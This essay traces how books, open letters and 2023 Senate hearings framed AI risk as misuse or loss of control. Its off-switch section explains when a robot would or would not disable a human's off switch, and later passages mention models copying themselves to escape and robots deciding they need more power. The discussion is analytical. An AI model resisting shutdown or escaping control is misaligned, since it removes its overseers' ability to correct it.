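Russell, who later testified to the Senate, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. Its chapter "Misuses of AI" has 29 pages and "Overly Intelligent AI" has 13, but the book also discusses the control problem elsewhere, for a total of about 125 of the 256 pages of main text. The misuse chapter covers surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons, as well as lost jobs, which are not misuse in the sense used here. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* quotes the chapter's opening warning about "the rapid rate of innovation in the malfeasance sector".

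Russell shared Bostrom's fear of a machine that pursues the wrong goal. He blamed engineers' practice of building machines to achieve a fixed objective, which assumed that people could state the objective correctly. He proposed three principles instead: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do.

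### Why an uncertain machine would accept the off switch

Bostrom's paperclip machine is sure of its goal, so it resists being switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, worked out when a machine unsure of its goal would not resist. In their model, a robot has thought of an action but does not know how much the human will like it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

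In *Human Compatible* the robot is deciding whether to book its busy owner a hotel room. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Its options are worth:

- **Acting at once:** the average of all the values, which is 10.
- **Switching itself off:** 0.
- **Waiting:** 18. There is a 60% chance that the booking is good for her, in which case she allows it, and the average value of a good booking is 30. Otherwise she presses the switch, and the result is 0.

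Waiting is the robot's best choice because the owner's veto removes only the bad outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the owner chooses well, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. The robot accepts the off switch because the owner is better informed about the action.

The proof depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it has a good idea of what it should do and the child is a poor judge. In general, the robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more certain and as the human makes more mistakes. This is awkward for Russell, because a machine that learns about people becomes more certain over time, and very capable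 machines may come to rate most human decisions as poor.

Later papers have tested the result under looser assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an uncertain robot can still have a reason to disable the switch, even when the human is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation. For example, a robot that knows something its owner does not may expect her to veto a good plan.

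The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to serve its owner. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists several obstacles to building such a machine. People often act against their own preferences. Their preferences conflict with other people's and change over time, and a machine might alter those preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

Even a complete solution to the control problem would not prevent misuse. Russell worried that a "Dr. Evil" could disable the safeguards, and he noted that the world has failed to stop people from releasing malicious software. The essay gave legislators little to act on, because Russell thought researchers had to agree on how to build safe machines before policymakers could know which rules made sense.

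### Ord's numbers

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, estimated the probabilities of these dangers in *The Precipice* (2020). According to a summary by Fodor (2020), a critic of the book, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. About ten percentage points of that come from AI that does not share human values, and about three from engineered pandemics.

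Ord presents the figures as his own judgement and, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, tells readers not to treat them as completely objective or precise, because they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". They also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he broke the AI figure into two parts: an even chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a one-in-five chance that they then lose control of their future. Surveys of researchers gave some support to the first part, but no comparable evidence supported the second, which rests on arguments like Bostrom's and Russell's.

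The pandemic figure has drawn similar criticism. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* contrasts Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics with his one in 10,000 for natural ones, and argues that he gives too little support for the higher number.

The two main figures do not compare loss of control with misuse, although readers sometimes take them that way. An engineered pandemic could start with a laboratory accident or an attack, and neither would require AI. Ord gives no separate figure for people misusing AI.

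### Christian and Crawford

Brian Christian, an American science writer, used *The Alignment Problem* (2020) to connect two groups of researchers who were drifting apart, those working on bias and those who fear superintelligence. He begins with software that mislabels or misjudges people because its training data were skewed, then turns to systems that exploit their rewards, such as a program that was meant to race a boat in a video game but instead circled a lagoon collecting points. Christian treats both as cases of machines that learned something other than what their makers intended, and he gives the two groups equal credit.

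In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford, an Australian scholar of technology, visited a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse to describe what AI takes from land and workers. She also traced how companies gather data without asking. Crawford considered the utopian and apocalyptic accounts of superintelligence to be twins, because both treat AI as a power separate from the firms that own it. The book fits neither the misuse nor the loss-of-control framing, because she saw the danger in the industry's ordinary operation rather than in terrorists or rebellious machines.

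### The British response

The House of Lords began an inquiry into the economic, ethical and social effects of AI in June 2017. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) was sent to be printed on 13 March, about a month after the malicious use report came out, and was published on 16 April. The Lords had heard about misuse before the malicious use report appeared, so any influence from Brundage and colleagues was in addition to that evidence. Chris Hankin, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, was one of the witnesses. In Imperial College London's *What does artificial intelligence mean for cyber security* (2018), he repeated another witness's point that many of the hacking tools now in common use probably began as state projects ten years earlier.

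The Lords devoted part of a chapter to criminal misuse. They recommended that bodies funding AI research should require applicants to say how others might misuse their work and what they would do to prevent it. They also criticised the British definition of an autonomous weapon, which hardly any real weapon would meet because it required a machine to understand "higher-level intent", but ministers kept the definition.

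Superintelligence had little part in the Lords committee's conclusions. A committee member wrote in SCL's *AI*, for a society of technology lawyers, that they were "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk". The committee's main message, according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), was that Britain should put ethics at the centre of AI. Rutland's *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'* reports that one of the committee's five proposed principles was that nobody should give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people". This sounds like an answer to loss of control, but it is aimed at people who might hand over that power, and it suits Scharre's subject better than Bostrom's.

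British officials came closer to addressing the control problem in September 2021, when the government's National AI Strategy promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Ord had advised the prime minister's office, and so had Russell, according to his publisher. Their arguments may well have reached the civil servants who wrote the strategy, though perhaps in meetings rather than through their books. On the day the strategy came out, Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted Ord by name at the United Nations, saying that humanity was "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". This is the clearest sign that any of these books influenced a head of government, but Johnson was speaking about climate change, which Ord thought a far smaller existential risk than AI.

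### The American commission

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists 15 commissioners, including Horvitz and Moore, who had testified to Ted Cruz in 2016, and Jason Matheny, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. The commissioners approved the report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

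The table sorts the 16 chapters of NSCAI's *The Final Report* by main subject, based on the commission's own summaries, to give a rough count. The chapter lengths come from the contents page of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), which has the same chapters as the published version.

| Main subject | Chapters | Pages in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries using AI against the United States | 1 | 8 |
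| Autonomous weapons and the risks of AI in war | 1 | 9 |
| Making government AI systems reliable enough to trust | 1 | 4 |
| Privacy and civil rights when the government uses AI | 1 | 7 |
| Bringing AI and skilled staff into the armed forces and intelligence agencies | 4 | 24 |
| Competition in technology, mainly with China | 8 | 47, not counting the last chapter |

No chapter of the commission's report is about an AI system escaping human control. The chapters on autonomous weapons and reliability come closest, at 13 pages in total. The weapons chapter deals with accidental escalation between armies, the danger that Scharre had described. The commission rejected a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons and asked the president to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted reliable systems partly because soldiers would refuse to use machines they did not trust.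 In a short passage elsewhere, it acknowledges that more general AI could require new methods for keeping systems aligned with human goals and values.

NSCAI's *Defending America in the AI Era* devotes only one chapter to hostile use, but cites rivals and criminals as the reason for most of the others. It names five threats: propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, cyber attacks, attacks on AI systems, and biotechnology, including pathogens designed with AI. A footnote defines a threat as "an adversary capability paired with a vulnerability". Under that definition, a system that went wrong by itself would not count as a threat, however much damage it did.

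The chapter opens by saying that AI transforms existing threats and creates new ones, a scheme very close to that of Brundage and colleagues. The resemblance could come from shared sources, since both works cite, for example, a 2017 paper by Matt Chessen on automated propaganda. To support its warning about systems that manipulate what citizens believe, the commission cites the Senate testimony that Horvitz gave to Cruz before becoming a commissioner.

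The link to Lee is weaker. The draft warns that China could overtake the United States as "the world's AI superpower" and recalls how AlphaGo shocked other countries into action. Both points are in *AI Superpowers*, but newspapers had made them too, and in 2017, a year before Lee's book, China's government had published its plan to lead the world in AI.

Schmidt's book appeared eight months after the commission's final report, so it cannot have influenced the commission. He wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at MIT. It discusses how AI will change knowledge, politics and war, and recommends that rival powers discuss limits on AI weapons as they once did with nuclear ones. The three men worry that people will come to rely on machines whose reasoning they cannot follow, but they pay more attention to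 governments than to machines with harmful goals. The book overlaps with the commission's report, probably because both reflect what Schmidt already thought. Critics suggested that the commission called for much more federal spending on AI because Schmidt stood to profit, since he held shares in Google's parent company and invested in AI start-ups while he was its chair.

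## 2023: newspaper essays, open letters and The Coming Wave

In mid-March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4. Over the next eleven weeks, warnings that had mostly circulated in books appeared in open letters, magazine essays and interviews, which were short enough for legislators to read quickly. The people behind them feared different things, and some did not make clear what they feared.

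### The request for a pause

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute went first with an open letter dated 22 March and released a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,100 people, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed when Fortune (2023) reported the letter on 29 March, and the count was 27,565 by 5 May. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that the letter had leaked early and that people had maliciously added false names to the list.

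The letter asks whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humanity, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The last two questions are about loss of control. The first sounds like misuse, but it doesn't mention people using the machines to spread propaganda, and the letter never mentions terrorists, hackers or pathogens. Several of its remedies would still help against such threats, such as outside audits, liability for harm, official tracking of large pools of computing power, and watermarks that would help trace leaked models.

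A footnote in the letter cites Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and Christian, as well as a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the harms of language models. Within days of the letter's publication, Bender, Gebru and their colleagues objected that it focused on imaginary dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing to people.

The day after the letter's release, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at the White House briefing and asked whether the administration would regulate AI, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed a number of the letter's concerns. Doocy then quoted a researcher's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The room laughed, and Jean-Pierre thanked him for the drama. The Blueprint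 dated from October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions.

### Yudkowsky's reply to the letter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had written about the control problem for some twenty years, and Bostrom had used his papers. On 29 March, Yudkowsky published an essay in TIME explaining that he had not signed the open letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

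Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew how to make a machine care about people, and that a superhuman machine that didn't would be dangerous for the same reason as Bostrom's paperclip machine. He said it would not stay confined to computers, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences. Engineers usually learn from failures, but he believed the first failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone. He guessed that making such AI safe could easily take thirty years, so he thought a six-month pause would help very little.

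Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every specialised chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would also be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even at some risk of nuclear war. After readers accused him of proposing nuclear strikes, he added a note explaining that he meant the risk of the other country retaliating.

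Misuse plays no part in this argument because Yudkowsky holds that such a technology "can have no true owner" and that a dictator who built it would die along with everyone else. He might have allowed one exception, for AI systems trained only on biology and not on text from the internet, though he would drop the idea if it complicated matters. Someone who feared misuse, such as engineered pandemics, would probably restrict those systems first. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, expanded the argument into a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

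### Hogarth, Hinton and a single sentence

Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI start-ups, published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the Financial Times on 13 April. He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" (quoted in Longreads, 2023). He blamed the companies racing to build it, including some he knew from the inside, and asked them to cooperate, spend more on alignment and accept some government oversight. He wrote about loss of control and said little about criminals or terrorists.

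Senators later heard Hogarth's essay quoted at a hearing, but it was in Britain that he gained a government role. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government chose him to chair its new taskforce on advanced AI models. Ministers had other reasons to pick him, since he had co-written a well-known annual report on the industry since 2018. But he had already described his fears about AI publicly and in detail, and ministers knew this when they chose him.

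Geoffrey Hinton was much better known. He had won a share of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on neural networks, the kind of program that underlies ChatGPT. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) summarised his interview with the newspaper. Hinton worried that people would no longer know what was true, that AI would take over more than drudge work, and that it was hard to keep "bad actors" from using it. He had not signed the pause letter, but he thought companies should not scale up their systems until they knew whether they could control them.

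Hinton's other interviews that week were mostly about control. Fortune (2023) reported that he had told MIT Technology Review he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought machines would become much more intelligent than people. Two days after the Times article he told a conference that he was "sounding the alarm", and according to MIT Sloan he then regarded AI as a fairly imminent existential threat. Someone who read only Prakash's headline, which was about bad actors, would have concluded that Hinton left Google over misuse.

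Asked about a worst case, Hinton imagined a bad actor such as Vladimir Putin letting robots create their own subgoals, according to Fortune (2023). A robot might then decide that it needed more power. In this example, deliberate misuse leads to loss of control, even for the person who started it.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement includes no cause, remedy or responsible party, so it hardly amounts to a frame in Entman's sense. Its wording covers a terrorist with a designed pathogen as well as a rogue machine. This made it easy to sign, including for people who were building the AI systems, and let politicians read into it whichever danger they already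 had in mind.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. But he had written in the New York Times in January, two months before the pause letter, that AI alarmed him, so he did not need any of these texts to persuade him.

### The Coming Wave

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and was then running the start-up Inflection AI, published *The Coming Wave* with the writer Michael Bhaskar in September 2023. The wave of the title is mainly AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, and the book's central worry is that both will become cheap and spread to everyone.

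Suleyman describes a seminar on technological risk where a speaker pointed out that a DNA synthesiser, which prints genetic material, would soon cost no more than a car and fit in a garage. The speaker thought a single person might then be able to kill a billion people. The others in the room did not want to believe it, and Suleyman thinks most powerful people react the same way to bad news about technology.

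Suleyman argues that AI could make mass killing easier for bad actors. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo underground. It had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a huge scale, but was held back mostly by the difficulty of making and spreading the poison. Cheap AI that helps with such work would lower that barrier for any later cult, as would better biology tools. Attackers also have an advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everything. Suleyman calls this asymmetry and names three other features that make the wave hard to handle: it develops very fast, the same tools serve almost any purpose, and some of them act without a person directing them.

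Containment, in the book, is the ability to monitor a technology, limit it and if necessary shut it down. It includes physical measures, such as keeping a dangerous system cut off from networks, as well as laws, treaties and researchers' habits. Suleyman argues from history that societies have almost never contained a technology. The Ottoman authorities held back the printing press for a long time but eventually allowed it. He considers nuclear weapons a partial exception, which he attributes to their enormous cost, the difficulty of obtaining the material, treaties and a good deal of luck. AI models, by contrast, are files that anyone can copy, and the cost of running them keeps falling.

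He also thinks containment could go too far. To stop every dangerous use, a government might have to watch every laboratory and computer, which would be a disaster of another kind. His last chapters propose ten measures meant to avoid both catastrophe and a surveillance state. The first is a much larger effort in technical safety research, and later ones include audits, licences for powerful systems and international treaties. Another is to buy time by using the choke points in the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

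Suleyman discusses superintelligence briefly. He accepts that a machine much cleverer than people might be impossible to contain, and compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, which are stronger than people but are kept in zoos. But he calls the debate about when superintelligence will arrive a "colossal red herring". He complains of meetings where he tried to raise false information, privacy or autonomous weapons and had to answer questions about the singularity, the supposed moment when machines surpass people. He prefers to watch for what he calls artificial capable intelligence, a system that could, for example, turn $100,000 into $1 million by trading online with little human help.

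In Suleyman's account, almost anyone could cause the harm, including criminals, cults, governments, and laboratory staff who make a mistake. He differs most from Bostrom on what has to go wrong. Bostrom's scenario requires one project to lose control of one machine once, whereas Suleyman thinks harm will come without any unusual failure, because technology spreads by default and somebody will abuse it. His remedy is to slow and supervise that spread. Most of the book concerns misuse and its effect on states, and loss of control takes up a few pages.

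Politicians who express views like Suleyman's may not have got them from his book, because he could also put his views to officials directly. In July 2023, two months before the book was published, he was at the White House when his company, Inflection, and six others made voluntary promises about AI safety. He also had an interest in how AI was regulated, since licensing would burden an established company less than a newcomer.

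### The objection that extinction is a distraction

Suleyman's complaint about meetings is a mild version of an objection that the journal Nature had made that June in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial compared the talk of doom to a magician's sleight of hand. According to the summary in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors argued that stories of an all-powerful machine push countries into a race to build one, which attracts investment to the industry and weakens the case for regulating it. They also said such stories let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion while misinformation and biased decisions continue.

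Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, answered the following year in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He begins from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real figure nearer one in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price thinks the acceptable risk of human extinction should be lower still.

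Price argues that the two sides therefore do not carry the same burden of proof. Someone who warns of extinction has to show only that the risk is not negligible, while someone who dismisses the warning has to be almost certain, and Nature's editors lacked the expertise to be that certain. Price considers the objection that this rule would forbid nearly everything, since anyone can invent a catastrophe with a tiny probability. He replies that the probabilities AI researchers give are far from tiny. He also asks why governments could not address both kinds of risk, since the same institutions would have to regulate both.

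Price is not neutral, since he signed the pause letter and co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. His rule is a good reason not to dismiss the danger without examining it, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget. Nature's complaint that such warnings benefit the companies repeating them would stand even if the danger were real.

### Testing the objection on readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of this claim, which they call the distraction hypothesis. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their predictions in advance. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about AI catastrophe, another read five about AI's present harms,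 a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines on people's ratings. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the rows on present harms would show clearly negative numbers. The last column gives the P value corrected for the number of tests, which researchers usually want below 0.05.

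| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
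| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The only result suggesting distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every outcome instead of one picked at random. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

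Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions immediately after people read a few headlines, so they could not detect any effects of years of such coverage. They also did not compare misuse with loss of control. Their category of present harms included deepfakes and misinformation, which are often misuse, along with bias and job losses, which mostly are not.

Nature's argument was mainly about institutions. A reader can become more worried about extinction and stay just as worried about fraud, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of sitting days, so a hearing on one danger leaves less time for others. Every member might still care about biased software while the only witness that month is a chief executive talking about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues set out the objection as four claims: talk of existential risk raises investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions,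 helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. An experiment on newspaper readers tests none of these claims, which would need evidence from witness lists, budgets and the text of bills.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for the first claim. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the alarm. On the second claim, they note that academics and campaigners signed the extinction statement alongside the executives, though this does not show which signatories had access to ministers. One of the paper's lead researchers, Risto Uuk, also works for the institute that organised the pause letter.

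### Readings for experts

Headlines may shift public opinion a little, but people who know the field could react differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each to one of four readings. Three were warnings, consisting of a short piece by Russell, Bill Joy's 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 forecast of very rapid progress. The fourth was a Wired article by Will Knight about a method for preventing people from removing the safeguards in freely available models. Field used it as the baseline because it covered malicious use without mentioning AGI or existential risk.

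Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They became slightly more concerned on average, but the differences between the readings were not statistically significant. Participants found Russell's piece the most plausible.

This is weak evidence that the choice of text does not matter. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed small or medium effects. None of the nine statements was specifically about misuse, so the survey could not show whether Knight's article changed anyone's mind about criminals and open models.

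The experts' opinions tended to follow from whether they saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off or as an agent that may resist. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suspects that unfamiliarity with safety research explains some of the scepticism. It is just as possible that the worry comes first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the research.

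### What the news covered

Newspapers are an obvious place to check whether warnings of extinction crowded out other dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to select the articles that described a negative effect and to sort the effects into categories. This left 16,312 articles, many of them in more than one category.

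| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks, such as sexual abuse imagery and weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential risks, including loss of control and misalignment | 7.2% |
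| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Fewer than one in thirteen articles mentioned an existential risk, even though the period included all of 2023. Right-leaning outlets mentioned one slightly more often than left-leaning outlets (9.1% against 6.8%). Economic worries alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles.

The table has no separate row for misuse. It puts deceiving voters under societal risks, instructions for a biological weapon under content safety, and some crimes under legal risks. Deception and manipulation, much of it political, appeared in 18.5% of articles, so misuse in the broad sense almost certainly received more coverage than loss of control. Most of that coverage was probably about fake videos and election lies rather than the pathogens in Suleyman's book.

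GPT-4o put about 15% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category, which is too few to reverse a gap this wide. A bigger problem is that Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. The Financial Times, which printed Hogarth's essay, and the New York Times, which broke the news about Hinton, both charge readers, and legislators and their staff are more likely than most people to have a subscription.

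## 2023 and 2024: what witnesses and legislators said at the first hearings

On 16 May 2023, two weeks after the news that Hinton had left Google, a US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a hearing on AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, who oversaw privacy and AI ethics at IBM; and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who had long criticised the methods behind ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The subcommittee held five more hearings on AI by the end of 2024.

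### Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording of a statement in what sounded like his own voice. ChatGPT had written the statement, and voice-cloning software trained on his speeches had read it. According to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) for Tech Policy Press, Blumenthal then listed the risks of disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and fraud, and said that the loss of millions of jobs was perhaps his biggest nightmare.

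The chair later read out a sentence in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. But the sentence comes from a 2015 blog post about machines that wipe people out while pursuing some other goal. Altman's argument owed something to Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* he recommended in the same post.

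Altman didn't correct him, but talked about jobs and called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". Marcus then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would do significant harm to the world, which could happen in many ways. He did not mention misuse or loss of control, though his answer could cover both.

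Altman was more specific when senators asked him for rules. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that AI had a "berserk wing" that might kill everyone, intentionally or not. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, and tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked how much he earned. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which abilities should trigger a licence, Altman named manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. Within an hour or so, he had proposed one test for loss of control and two for misuse, and the senators spent little time on any of them.

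Licensing was popular. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence, and wanted an agency that could take licences away. The law firm Pillsbury counted him, Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency. Montgomery disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and leave enforcement to existing agencies.

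Much of the remaining time went to elections, copyright, privacy and Congress's failure to regulate social media. Senator Josh Hawley asked about a paper in which a language model predicted answers to opinion surveys, and asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), put election integrity and company liability in its headline.

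### Three witnesses in July

The witnesses at the second hearing, on 25 July, were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton; and Stuart Russell. All three had signed the statement on extinction, but Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows that they emphasised different dangers.

Amodei grouped the risks by when he expected them. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation already existed, misuse of systems that were good at science would come next, and systems that acted on their own might threaten humanity later. His opening statement focused on the second group. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the steps require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the difficulty of obtaining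 it protects the public. Amodei said current systems could fill in some of these steps, though incompletely and unreliably, and might fill in all of them in two or three years. He asked Congress to keep advanced chips and models away from hostile actors, to require tests before release and to pay for better tests.

His forecast was an extrapolation, and he gave the senators no figures to check it against. It has held up fairly well in one respect, since Anthropic and other developers tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help.

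Russell asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He repeated the warning from *Human Compatible* about machines with fixed objectives. Language models worried him more, because they learn by imitating people and may pick up human goals that nobody can inspect. The longer *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* refers readers to *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and his own work for scenarios of people losing control. It also cites Hogarth's essay, mainly for how much money investors were putting into AGI.

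The same document contains more evidence on misuse than Amodei's opening statement. In one experiment, students at MIT questioned chatbots for an hour and got the names of four candidate pandemic pathogens and of DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. In another, researchers set a drug-discovery program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It proposed 40,000 in under six hours, many of them predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. Neither experiment tested whether anyone could make the pathogens or the molecules.

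In 2022 Russell had thought that lawmakers had to wait until researchers agreed on how to build safe machines, but now he proposed rules. Developers would have to be able to shut down every copy of a system, and would have to do so if it broke into other computers or replicated itself. Regulators would take a system off the market if it did certain things, such as defaming real people or helping terrorists build biological weapons. He admitted that nobody could yet write a rule that would ban only the systems that threatened humanity's existence. But a company would have to find out how a withdrawn system worked before selling it again, and he hoped this would increase funding for safety research.

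Bengio gave the two dangers equal weight. He said severe harm could come from malicious people using AI or, without anyone intending it, from a system whose strategies did not match human values. He told governments to watch who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems are aligned, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. He estimated that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI a hundredfold, but did not explain the calculation. For the remaining risk, he wanted several non-profit laboratories in different democracies to develop defences. He did not want a single country to control a superhuman AI, in case its government stopped being democratic.

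The witnesses disagreed more about foreign rivals than about which danger was real. Amodei wanted the United States to keep its lead over its adversaries, Bengio wanted an agreement with China on safety rules, and Russell, who had been in China a month earlier, thought Americans slightly overstated the Chinese threat. All three favoured testing and worried about companies publishing the weights of ever larger models, which nobody can recall once they are published.

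### What Blumenthal repeated

Blumenthal had read the testimony beforehand, and he combined its two dangers, misuse and loss of control. In his opening remarks he described the public's fear of an intelligent device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", which might create pandemic viruses either because people designed it to or by mistake. Later he spoke of a superhuman AI that could develop such a virus on its own, decide on its own that Joe Biden should not be president, or poison Washington's water supply. The virus example came from Amodei, who had described it as the work of a human attacker.

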